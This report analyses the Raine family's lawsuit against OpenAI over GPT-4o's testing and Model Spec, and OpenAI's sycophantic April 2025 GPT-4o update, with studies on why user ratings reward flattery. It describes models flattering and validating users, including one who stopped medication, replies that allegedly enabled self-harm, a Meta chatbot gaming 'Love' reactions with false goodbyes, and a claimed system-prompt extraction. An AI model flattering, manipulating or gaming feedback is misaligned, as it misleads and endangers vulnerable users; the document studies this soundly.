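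Those results weaken the claim that a few more weeks in 2024 would have fixed the problem, because OpenAI still had no such test 15 months later. But they strengthen a broader claim of negligence by the Raines. Once OpenAI measured the problem, it took about seven weeks to produce a version that did far better on the company's own tests. This suggests that OpenAI could have made large improvements earlier if it had looked for the problem. The scores come from deliberately difficult conversations, so they don't show that GPT-5 mishandled most ordinary ones.

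The Raines say staff wanted more time for red teaming, which could have uncovered the danger without a ready-made test. With a few extra weeks, a psychologist might have posed as a lonely user over many sessions to follow up the signs of emotional attachment that OpenAI later noted in its system card. But there is no evidence that anyone proposed this before the launch.

The lawyers also argue that OpenAI knew its safeguards were flawed. On 26 August 2025, the day the Raines sued, the company published a blog post explaining that its safeguards were less reliable in long conversations, where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". The lawyers call this an admission of a flaw that OpenAI had hidden. But they say only that the company found it either during the shortened tests or in the months that followed. If OpenAI found the flaw later, the failure was in how it maintained the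 product, not in the launch.

Even if testers had caught a fault in May 2024, a later update might have brought it back. OpenAI updated GPT-4o at least once before Adam Raine began using it regularly, and several more times before he died. Any of those updates could have changed how the model responded to vulnerable users, so a full account of what went wrong would have to include the checks on all of them.

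The complaint also includes a safety argument that does not depend on the launch. The lawyers say OpenAI had software that could recognise when a user was in danger, and the company already stopped ChatGPT from reproducing copyrighted text, yet it never ended a conversation with Adam Raine. If that is right, OpenAI could have intervened in 2025 however badly it had tested the model in 2024.

### The Model Spec changes

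The Raines' other main allegation is that OpenAI deliberately weakened its written rules on suicide, first on 8 May 2024, five days before the launch, and again on 12 February 2025. They compare the versions of the Model Spec from those dates with guidelines from July 2022.

In its 2022 guidelines, OpenAI told the model to refuse requests for inappropriate content with a phrase such as "I can't answer that". One category was self-harm, defined as content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" it. According to Edelson PC, this meant that ChatGPT had to refuse any discussion of suicide. The definition is narrower than that, because someone who says they feel suicidal and wants to talk is not obviously asking for content that promotes, encourages, or depicts self-harm.

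In the May 2024 text, OpenAI told the model to give people with mental health problems "a space" to feel heard, encourage them to seek support, and offer crisis resources where appropriate. It also told the model not to "change or quit the conversation". The lawyers object most to that instruction because they believe ending the conversation is sometimes safest. They acknowledge that OpenAI told the model not to encourage or enable self-harm.

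OpenAI kept most of this approach in February 2025 and described it in more detail. It now told the model to acknowledge the user's feelings, "gently encourage" them to consider further support, avoid normalising harmful behaviour and never quit the conversation. The list of disallowed content did not mention suicide. Instead, under the heading "Take extra care in risky situations", OpenAI told the model to try to prevent imminent harm and to avoid advice that could lead to immediate injury. The lawyers say OpenAI removed suicide from the list, but they quote only the February list and no earlier one that included it.

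The wording did change, and "never change or quit the conversation" is a questionable rule for someone in immediate danger. An abrupt refusal can also be dangerous, since it may leave a person alone when they ask for help. OpenAI could have had good reasons for keeping the conversation going, though it would still have needed to check that the model did so safely.

Publishing a new version of the Model Spec does not change a model that is already running, which weakens the Raines' claim that OpenAI "reprogrammed" ChatGPT through the Spec and that its rules caused the harm. The replies the family complains about also seem to break those rules, which told the model not to enable self-harm. A simpler explanation is that OpenAI failed to make GPT-4o follow its own policy, especially in long conversations. That would still be a serious fault, but better testing would address it more directly than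 returning to the 2022 wording.

The lawyers' explanations for the new rules also don't fit together easily. They argue in one part of the complaint that the rushed launch forced OpenAI to write contradictory instructions, and in another that OpenAI removed the refusal rule on purpose to keep people talking. Lawyers are free to plead alternatives, and a rushed document can contain deliberate choices. But one of their examples of the rush, the instruction to "take extra care", comes from the February 2025 text, so OpenAI had nine months after the launch to consider it.

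As evidence of the effect, the lawyers report that Adam Raine's use of ChatGPT rose from under an hour a day in December 2024 to nearly four hours by March 2025. The February revision happened during that period, but so did at least two model updates and any changes in his life.

### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI answered the complaint on 25 November 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*, the company argued that Adam Raine had misused ChatGPT and disguised his intentions to get around its safeguards. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) reported that OpenAI claimed ChatGPT had directed him to crisis services and trusted people more than 100 times.

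OpenAI also relied on its terms of use, arguing that they barred people under 18 and required users to accept that they used ChatGPT at their "sole risk", according to Stocktwits' *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*. PC Gamer reported that OpenAI cited its policies against using the chatbot for suicide or self-harm, and denied responsibility partly because the teenager allegedly had suicidal thoughts before he started using it.

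The referrals show that ChatGPT did tell him to get help, but it could still have carried on with a harmful conversation after recommending a crisis line, as the family argues. A court would need to see when the referrals came and what ChatGPT wrote next.

The misuse defence looks weaker. A manufacturer in California can be liable when someone misuses its product in a way it could reasonably have foreseen. Before GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI had written instructions for handling conversations about suicide, so it would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen them. It has a better chance with the narrower argument that it could not have foreseen the particular steps the user took to get around the safeguards.

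OpenAI can make all these arguments without defending the week of tests. Stocktwits reported that Jay Edelson, the family's lead lawyer, told CNBC that OpenAI had ignored the family's evidence that it rushed GPT-4o to market "without full testing". That is an opponent's description of the filing, and even if it is accurate, it would not mean that OpenAI had conceded the point, because California generally allows a defendant to deny an ordinary complaint as a whole.

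OpenAI published *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) the same day. The company expressed sympathy for the family and said their complaint used selected parts of the chats. It wrote about improving its safeguards but did not mention how it had tested GPT-4o before release. The most detailed defence of those tests is therefore still the one the Preparedness team's representative gave the Washington Post in 2024.

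### Where the cases stand

OpenAI supported the request to coordinate the California cases, but the Raines and First County Bank, the plaintiff in another suit, opposed it. Coordination can delay the plaintiffs who sued first, which may be why the Raines objected. On 3 February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy put twelve cases under one proceeding and halted them until a new judge took over. In the meantime, the parties could not file motions to force the release of evidence, though they still had to negotiate over existing requests, according to the San Francisco Superior Court order. That delayed the process most likely to bring out OpenAI's messages about the launch.

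In July, Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that plaintiffs' lawyers expected the proceeding to grow from about two dozen suits to 50 or more, and that the litigation could last for years. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). When KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* on 1 December 2026, the families were still waiting to learn whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible, and apparently no trial date had been set.

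A related federal case concerns a man who killed his mother and then himself, allegedly under ChatGPT's influence. In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause it because the state cases would not settle all of its claims, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He did not decide whether OpenAI had tested its models properly.

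The best-documented dispute over evidence so far is about Adam Raine's conversations. OpenAI gave the court his chat transcripts under seal and wrote in December 2025 that the family had chosen to keep only some of them confidential. The transcripts may show whether ChatGPT contributed to his death, but they cannot show who set the launch date or who refused the testers more time.

The eight states that sued in October 2026 make a broader case. According to Bernard and Hendrix, their main charge is that OpenAI deceived the public, and parents in particular, by saying its products were safe without a good basis for the claim. The states also accuse the company of moving from one model to the next with insufficient safety testing, and they cite whistleblowers. In Bernard and Hendrix's summary, the complaint concerns OpenAI's general conduct and doesn't include the Raines' specific story about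 Altman, Google and a single week. Florida had sued over similar concerns in June, and California brought its own case in November.

The states may have to prove less about the launch than the Raines do. To show deception, they could argue that OpenAI promised more safety than its testing justified, without having to prove that another month of tests would have prevented a particular death. The Preparedness representative's criticism of the arrangement would help them.

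## What was wrong with the April 2025 update, and what did testers say before it shipped?

OpenAI has admitted much more about the April 2025 update than about the 2024 launch. In its post-mortem of 2 May, a week after the release, it described a fault in the training and acknowledged that some testers had doubts. That November, Hill and Valentino-DeVries published employees' accounts of the same weeks. The employees agreed with OpenAI on most of the events, but they described a much more specific warning from the testers.

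### How the model behaved

Flattery was the update's most conspicuous fault, but OpenAI wrote that the new version also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT’s ‘annoying’ new personality* (Nolan, 2025) describes an exchange in which a user claimed to be both "god" and a "prophet" and the model replied, "That's incredibly powerful." VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes another in which a user proposed selling excrement on a stick as a gag gift. The model called the idea "viral gold" and suggested investing $30,000 in it. In a more worrying case, which Georgetown Law cites, a user wrote that they had stopped taking their medication and could hear radio signals through the walls. The model answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth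 so clearly and powerfully."

People posted these examples because they were shocking, and at least one user was only pretending to be paranoid. The examples show what the model could do, but not how often it behaved that way, and OpenAI gave no figure in either of its two statements on the update. The closest thing to a count comes from Connor Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture. He said that after the update strangers sent him at least ten times as many "universal theories of intelligence and consciousness" a day as usual, though he called this purely anecdotal.

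### What went wrong in training

The April 2025 update combined several changes to GPT-4o, including better use of user feedback, better use of memory (what ChatGPT retains from a person's earlier conversations) and fresher training data. Each had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that the combined changes weakened the influence of its "primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy. One change was a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believed had probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

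An example with invented scores shows how changes that are harmless separately can do damage together. Suppose someone asks for an opinion of a weak business plan. A candid answer gets 0.7 from the main reward and 0.4 from the thumbs signal, while a flattering answer gets 0.5 and 0.8. Engineers are considering two changes, each of which would move a tenth of the total weight from the main reward to the thumbs signal.

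| Training set-up | Weight of main reward | Weight of thumbs signal | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the changes | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Either change alone | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Both changes | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.62 |

The candid answer's first total is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.64. It still scores higher than the flattering answer with either change alone, so an engineer who tests the changes one at a time sees nothing wrong. With both changes, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.62 to 0.58. The flattering answer takes the lead when the weight of the main reward falls below two-thirds.

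In the bottom row, flattery gets the higher total score even though the main reward has more weight than the thumbs signal. This is because the main reward is only 0.2 higher for candour, while the thumbs signal is 0.4 higher for flattery. A company could therefore give users' ratings less than half the weight and still end up with a model that flatters.

Memory and fresher data are not reward signals, so if they contributed to the sycophancy, they did so in some other way. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. In *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* (2025), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz predicted that memory would make flattery more effective, because a model with more information about a person can better predict what they want to hear.

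Small changes of emphasis had caused trouble at OpenAI before. *OpenAI overrode concerns of expert testers to release sycophantic GPT-4o* (Franzen, 2025) quotes Andrew Mayne, a former member of OpenAI's technical staff, on an old argument with a colleague who wanted to replace "polite" with "helpful" in an example prompt. Mayne showed that a model told only to be helpful could become so compliant that a user could steer it into sexual content within a few turns, and the word "polite" stayed in the prompt.

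### Why ratings reward flattery

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, explained the problem in OpenAI (2025), an episode of the company's podcast published that July. He said OpenAI trains the model to answer in ways that would get more thumbs-ups, and that the model can become more sycophantic if this is "balanced incorrectly". He said users might enjoy hearing good things about themselves, but he did not think this was good in the long term.

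The machine learning researcher Nathan Lambert offered a more technical explanation in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (2025). A standard reward model learns from pairs of answers, one of which a person preferred, whereas a thumbs-up rates a single answer. Lambert inferred that OpenAI had trained a separate model to predict users' ratings, and that GPT-4o could too easily score well on it. He argued that training with several rewards always optimizes the simplest one. That is too strong as a general rule, since the weight given to each reward also matters, but it fits OpenAI's account of a main reward that lost influence to an easier one.

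Lambert also quoted John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had left by then. Schulman thought sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. For example, someone who has just described their own business plan is badly placed to judge whether it deserves praise. A hired rater with no stake in the plan has less reason to reward flattery, although raters have their own biases.

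It is unclear how new OpenAI's use of ratings was. In the post-mortem, OpenAI described thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an additional signal introduced by the update, which surprised Willison because the company had been collecting such ratings for a couple of years. But in its first statement on the rollback, a few days earlier, OpenAI wrote as if using this feedback was a normal part of shaping its models. Both descriptions could be accurate if OpenAI had previously used the ratings indirectly, for example to choose training examples, and first used them as a direct reward in this update.

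Employees gave Hill and Valentino-DeVries a simpler explanation than the one in the post-mortem. They said teams had examined what went into HH and traced the problem to one cause, training that gave too much weight to exchanges users had liked. OpenAI had more cautiously described a combination of changes that "may have played a part". OpenAI could test the two explanations by retraining the model several times, leaving out a different change each time, and measuring how much each version flattered people, but the post-mortem describes no such experiment. Both explanations include the user ratings, so that part of the diagnosis is fairly secure.

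Some of the flattery may have come from the system prompt instead. Georgetown Law reported that Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, wrote on X that the update had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted that message, which included the instruction "Try to match the user's vibe". If the text is genuine, it could have led the model to echo an angry or grandiose user.

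The system prompt is unlikely to be the whole explanation. OpenAI rewrote it on Sunday night and began replacing the model itself the next day, which would probably have been unnecessary if the new prompt had solved the problem. Joanne Jang, then head of Model Behavior, told users in a Reddit Q&A that system prompts were too blunt for subtle behaviour such as disagreeing gracefully, VentureBeat reported. OpenAI did not say in its post-mortem which prompt the testers had used. If it was different from the one at launch, they may have judged a milder version of the model than the public got.

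Jang also acknowledged that it had been a mistake to give too much weight to short-term feedback, which could produce excessive praise. Her most quoted remark, "We didn't bake in enough nuance", is harder to interpret. Franzen and Georgetown Law thought it referred to the use of thumbs-up ratings. VentureBeat's earlier article connected it with efforts to reduce false statements, and said those efforts had led models to hedge compulsively.

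### How OpenAI chose HH

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, who had come from consumer technology companies, oversaw the update. In early 2023, OpenAI had hired an audience measurement firm to track how often people used the chatbot. Turley told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this was controversial at the time because researchers were used to judging their work by whether a demonstration impressed people. By April 2025, the share of users who returned each day or week had become an important measure.

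For the April update, engineers made many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different recipes, aiming to improve science, coding and vaguer qualities such as intuition. They gave the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety to some users in an A/B test. Four employees said users preferred the answers from one version, called HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

OpenAI wrote in the post-mortem only that the users who tried the model seemed to like it. The employees' detail about users returning daily is evidence of a commercial benefit as well as of satisfaction. On the podcast, Turley said that OpenAI did not optimise for time spent in the product and cared about long-term retention, such as whether someone comes back three months later. A rise in daily use during a short trial does not measure long-term retention, and it was not clearly good for users. In a study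 of 981 people that OpenAI had run with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though loneliness may have led some of them to use it more.

According to the employees, the vibe check came next, and the Model Behavior team thought HH felt off. The team found it too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user in over-the-top language. OpenAI's general description of its process, however, puts hands-on testing before the A/B test. If the testers objected that early, OpenAI gave the model to some users despite their doubts. The employees' account implies that they objected later, when it was harder to argue against HH because it had already outperformed the other versions.

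OpenAI described the decision as a choice between launching the update and withholding it "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". The update had scored well and users were content with it, but some staff had misgivings that, by OpenAI's account, they could not fully explain. Lambert sympathised. He estimated that a company checks hundreds of signals before a release, and thought that researchers' training inclines them to trust measurements over gut feeling. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI went with the metrics. Neither account names who made the decision.

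OpenAI's framing leaves out a third option, which was to wait until someone found out what felt off. Mowshowitz argued that a company might investigate and still launch, but that it should at least know why its testers were uneasy before launching. The staff could have investigated quickly by giving HH and the March 2025 version the same few dozen bad business plans, false beliefs and reckless decisions, and comparing the replies.

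OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, although better tools than an improvised list already existed. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022. After HH came out, an independent developer, Tim Duffy, had a small public benchmark available by the time VentureBeat reported on the rollback. OpenAI was researching emotional reliance and mirroring, in which a model copies the user's mood or views, but had not made either part of its release checks.

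OpenAI's failure to test for sycophancy is hard to excuse because it had written in its Model Spec that the model should act as a "firm sounding board" for a user's ideas "rather than a sponge that doles out praise". Steven Adler, who had worked on safety and policy research at OpenAI, told Fortune that it was concerning to see the company deploy a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". After the post-mortem, he praised OpenAI for admitting plainly that it had run no sycophancy evaluations, and said he hoped it would now test for every goal in the Spec.

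### Did the testers warn about sycophancy?

The two accounts seem to conflict on this point. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing. It said some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and some had indicated that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

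Both can be literally true. Excessive validation is a matter of tone, and a tester could have complained about over-the-top language without using the word "sycophancy". The testers may also have raised one thing in their feedback on HH and another on Slack, and OpenAI's denial covers only the hands-on testing. In the same sentence, OpenAI acknowledged that it had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and some of that discussion may have taken place in the Slack channel. Hill and Valentino-DeVries mention the channel before they describe the release decision, but they don't say when it was created. Staff might have opened it because of HH or because of an earlier concern about GPT-4o.

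It is also unclear how a tester would have explicitly flagged the problem. OpenAI admitted that its process for reviewing a model's general behaviour was "less robust and formalized" than its process for the safety risks it tracked. There was no test for sycophancy, so a tester who noticed flattery could do little except tell colleagues.

If the employees are right, the post-mortem is misleading, even though each statement in it may be accurate. It suggests that the testers felt vaguely uneasy and that the company recognised what this meant only later. In the employees' version, the team had already identified the behaviour that users complained about within days of the release. This difference matters because a manager can reasonably give less weight to a feeling than to a specific complaint that the model is doing something the company's own rules discourage.

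The employees' account also needs caution, because they spoke to reporters months after the update had become notorious, and somebody who felt uneasy in April might honestly remember the feeling as more precise than it was. The Slack channel is better evidence than anyone's memory of the vibe check, because three people described it and its messages would carry dates. It seems likely that the team had recognised the problem and was discussing it by name, but that nobody turned the discussion into a formal finding against HH. Georgetown Law listed the company's internal messages about sycophancy before 25 April among the things it wanted to know. Those messages could show whether the people who approved the release had heard the specific complaint or only the vague one.

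In March, Altman and other OpenAI leaders had also received a wave of puzzling emails from users who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman forwarded the emails and asked some of his lieutenants to look into them. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said the emails alerted the company to "new behaviour we hadn't seen before". They concerned earlier versions of the model, not HH, but they make it harder to see the testers' unease as an isolated matter of taste.

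### The weekend after the release

On 25 April, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had updated GPT-4o and "improved both intelligence and personality", although the testers had doubted the updated model's personality. Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025) treated his post as the announcement. A week later, OpenAI wrote that it had not proactively announced the update because it had expected the change to be fairly subtle. This is hard to reconcile with Altman's post, unless OpenAI did not count a post by its chief executive as an announcement.

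Complaints began right away. One user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", and the model replied that the idea "has potential". Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive in November 2023, warned that tuning models to please people at the expense of honesty was dangerous. Meanwhile, OpenAI spent two days monitoring early use and feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. Its monitoring was therefore poorly suited to finding the people the model might hurt most.

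By Sunday the company had decided to abandon HH, and the new system prompt was a stopgap until staff could replace the model. On Monday the ChatGPT teams gathered in an improvised war room at OpenAI's San Francisco offices. "We need to solve it frickin' quickly," Turley recalled thinking. OpenAI switched users back to the old version in stages to avoid causing new faults, starting with free users. On Tuesday Altman wrote that the rollback was complete for free users and that he hoped paying users would have it later that day, according to Nolan.

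Chen thought OpenAI had handled the episode well. He said on the podcast that only a small fraction of its heaviest users had flagged the problem and many ordinary users had not noticed it, yet the company had still caught it fairly early. OpenAI does deserve credit for responding quickly, but if most people did not notice the flattery, that is worrying, because people who believe undeserved praise have no reason to complain about it. OpenAI reversed the update quickly partly because its flattery was so clumsy. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley, made this point on X at the time, writing that GPT-4o was "really, really bad at being a sycophant".

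Lambert wrote that a surprising number of well-respected people he knew in AI believed OpenAI had wanted a more flattering chatbot and had withdrawn it only because of the reaction. He disagreed, and attributed the episode to an error in training and evaluation. He had talked to people who train models' behaviour at the leading companies, and found that they were not thinking about increasing retention. The improvised war room supports him, since a company that had planned the change would not have needed to search for its cause. Still, the employees' account shows that OpenAI measured whether people came back and that HH did well on this measure. Because flattery can bring people back, selecting models on this measure could have favoured it without anyone asking for it.

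### The version OpenAI went back to

OpenAI said publicly that it had restored a version with "more balanced" behaviour, which was GG, the March 2025 version. At its release on 27 March, OpenAI described GG as more intuitive, creative and collaborative, with clearer, more natural communication, according to the notes reproduced in *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2025). It also promised fewer emojis. Willison (2025), in *GPT-4o got another update in ChatGPT*, noted that GG had just reached second place on LM Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by people's votes between anonymous answers.

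GG, the update before HH, was also too flattering, by Altman's account. While OpenAI was still working on fixes for HH, its latest update, he wrote that "the last couple of" GPT-4o updates had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying", though he added that parts of it were very good. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also counted GG among the sycophantic versions. They reported that OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

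The restored version probably was "more balanced" than HH, but OpenAI published no sycophancy scores for either, so outsiders could not tell how much of the problem the rollback had removed. The company could have gone back to the January 2025 version and accepted a weaker model for a few weeks while it worked on the personality, but that version would not necessarily have been safer. GG appeared only on 27 March, so unless nearly all of March's strange emails arrived in the last few days of the month, an earlier version was already affecting some people in the same way.

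Going back to GG therefore reversed the change that had caused the outcry but did not address a tendency that OpenAI's chief executive had publicly acknowledged. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died. The reporters do not tie most of these cases to a particular version, and HH was in general use for only a few days in late April, so it cannot account for crises that began before then or long afterward. They write that ChatGPT remained a "yes-man echo chamber" for some people throughout that spring and summer. GPT-5 was less validating when it took over that August, and GPT-4o left ChatGPT altogether on 13 February 2026, according to OpenAI.

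## Why did user tests favour a model that testers thought was off?

Users in OpenAI's A/B test reacted to HH's answers to their own questions, while the staff who ran the vibe check tried many kinds of conversation and asked whether the model followed the Model Spec. So the testers could be right that something was wrong with HH even though users liked it.

### What the A/B test recorded

The ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns that OpenAI collected in its A/B tests are all useful. OpenAI wrote that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A side-by-side choice is fair in one respect, because the same person judges two answers to the same question. Usage patterns are informative because people tend not to return to a product they don't find useful.

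But none of these measures shows whether praise was accurate. If someone submits a bad business plan and gives a thumbs-up to a glowing reply, OpenAI's data show only that the user was satisfied.

Patterns of use are also ambiguous. One person may open ChatGPT every day because it helps with work and another because they have come to depend on it, but both raise the return rate equally. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI says that spending less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. It also says that it tracks how regularly people come back, which it takes as evidence that they find ChatGPT useful. Both statements are reasonable, but a company that holds both needs a way to tell useful visits from compulsive ones.

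OpenAI admitted in its post-mortem that the A/B tests "didn't have the right signals" to show sycophancy in enough detail. It has not published how many people took part, how long the test ran or how far ahead HH was. Outsiders also cannot tell what users liked about HH. An A/B test compares whole versions, and engineers had also been trying to improve HH's science and coding, so some of the preference may have been for better answers.

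### People rate agreement highly

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether people prefer a chatbot that takes their side, using three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute, and read a reply that either supported or criticised that person's behaviour. In the third, 800 people talked with a chatbot for eight rounds about a conflict from their own lives.

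Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and said they were about 13% more likely to go back for similar advice. In the live chats, people who got the sycophantic chatbot were 25% more convinced that they were right in the dispute and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They often described the chatbot as "objective" or "fair", so asking users whether a model flatters them would not be a reliable check.

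The experiments measured what people said they would do, not whether they returned. They also compared an approving chatbot with a disapproving one, without a neutral version, so part of the gap could be a dislike of criticism. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because people often read neutral replies as approval.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk briefly to three unlabelled chatbots and then choose which to continue with. One was sycophantic and agreed with them, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. The sycophantic chatbot was the choice of 54.6% of people, compared with the third expected if they had chosen at random. People who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one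 were more likely to mention objective advice. In a separate experiment with 391 people, participants thought the sycophantic chatbot gave more emotional support than the neutral one but no better practical information.

The newest study complicates this. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested four versions of one model: one instructed to put accuracy first, two instructed to be sycophantic to different degrees, and one given no special instructions. When a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version still ended up with the right one 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the version without special instructions and 9% for the most sycophantic version.

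Two hundred people then each discussed policy questions with one of the four versions. On a five-point scale, the accurate version was rated 3.66 for respect, against 4.47 for the most sycophantic, and it also had the lowest satisfaction of the four. But neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the ordinary one, which already agreed with users' stated views 72% of the time on one benchmark. The number of messages exchanged did not differ significantly between versions either.

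This matters because HH replaced GG, which Altman said was also too flattering. If extra flattery brings no gain once a model is already agreeable, HH's lead must have come from something else, such as better answers about science. Or flattery may have brought a small gain that a large trial could detect but a study with about 50 people per version could miss. Either way, OpenAI's A/B test would have been a poor safeguard, because it would have rewarded the flattery or failed to penalise it.

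Evidence from a commercial chatbot suggests that users can respond more favourably to a worse model. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Meta trained its chatbot partly to earn heart-shaped "Love" reactions from users. The team trained three versions, giving the new signal a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 while keeping the weights on helpfulness and safety fixed, and tested each on at least a million prompts from real users.

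| Weight on "Love" signal | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The version that users reacted to most warmly was also the least helpful, according to a scoring model that Meta had trained on experts' judgements. People often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, and this version had learned to say goodbye even when the user wasn't leaving. In one example, it repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. A company that looked only at the number of hearts would have chosen this version. The team noticed the goodbyes by reading the replies, which is similar to what OpenAI's testers did in a vibe check.

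### Effects that take weeks to appear

In its first statement on the rollback, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. If the A/B test compared HH with GG, it can't have lasted more than four weeks, because GG came out on 27 March and HH on 24 April. The test was probably shorter, since engineers had to build HH and choose between several candidates.

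In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) measured how much a first impression can mislead. They altered the internal activity of an open model from Meta to make five versions, whose manner ranged from cold and formal to warm and friendship-seeking. Just over 2,000 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks and rated each conversation.

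In the first session, people rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the lead had shrunk to 4 points, so a company that tested these models for a day would have seen an advantage nearly three times as large as the one that lasted. People who had the friendlier versions also reported more sadness at the end of their conversations, and this difference grew over the month. Kirk and colleagues concluded that short-term preferences of the kind companies use in training overestimate how much people will like such behaviour in the long run. The figures do not transfer directly to HH, because friendliness is different from flattery.

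A longer user test might not have revealed the problem. Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial in which 1,364 people either discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or had no chatbot. People in the sycophantic group consistently rated their conversations as more helpful than the other chatbot groups did, and felt better after them. The disadvantage appeared only when the researchers asked about life outside the chat. The sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, although they spent just as much time with other people.

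The difference is small, and the researchers had classed the measure as exploratory, so the result needs repeating. It still shows that what a trial measures matters as much as how long it runs. OpenAI could have run its A/B test for three weeks and seen HH stay ahead throughout without learning anything about users' friendships.

Some users eventually tire of flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), an analysis of posts by ChatGPT users, describes people who found the chatbot's feedback meaningless once they realised it would validate any position. Others valued the validation as a form of support. An average rating taken late in a trial would combine both groups and could make users look mildly content.

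### Harm to a small number of people

Even a long trial with good questions can miss a serious problem if it affects very few people and the company looks only at averages. An example with partly invented numbers shows why.

Suppose OpenAI gives the old version of a model to 100,000 people and a new version to another 100,000. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be 70 people in the first group. Suppose also, purely for illustration, that the new version doubles that number to 140. OpenAI's estimate dates from six months after HH and does not show that ChatGPT caused anybody's symptoms, since some people in any large population are ill.

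We also assume that half the people in each group would normally come back the next day, and that all 70 extra people become so absorbed that they return when they otherwise would not have. The standard error in the table is how much the difference between the two groups would typically vary by chance alone.

| What the company counts | Old version | New version | Difference | Standard error | Difference ÷ standard error |
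|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users who return the next day | 50,000 | 50,070 | 70 | 224 | 0.3 |
| Users with possible signs of psychosis or mania | 70 | 140 | 70 | 14.5 | 4.8 |

The return rate rises from 50% to 50.07%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. In the direct count, the same 70 people make a difference of 4.8 standard errors. Statisticians usually take about two as a sign of a real effect. The standard error for the second row is the square root of 70 + 140.

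A bigger trial would not make the return rate a useful warning. With ten million people in each group, a rise of 0.07 percentage points would be about three standard errors, so the company would notice it, but as a small improvement, because more people were coming back. A bigger trial would help only if the company used the direct count. With 10,000 people in each group, that count would be 14 against 7, which could easily be chance.

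Real counts would also include false positives. OpenAI compares its measurements with screening for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose the software also wrongly flags 0.2% of healthy users, or about 200 in each group. The counts would then be 340 and 270, and the difference would fall to 2.8 standard errors. That is less conclusive, but still a good reason to read some of the conversations before a launch.

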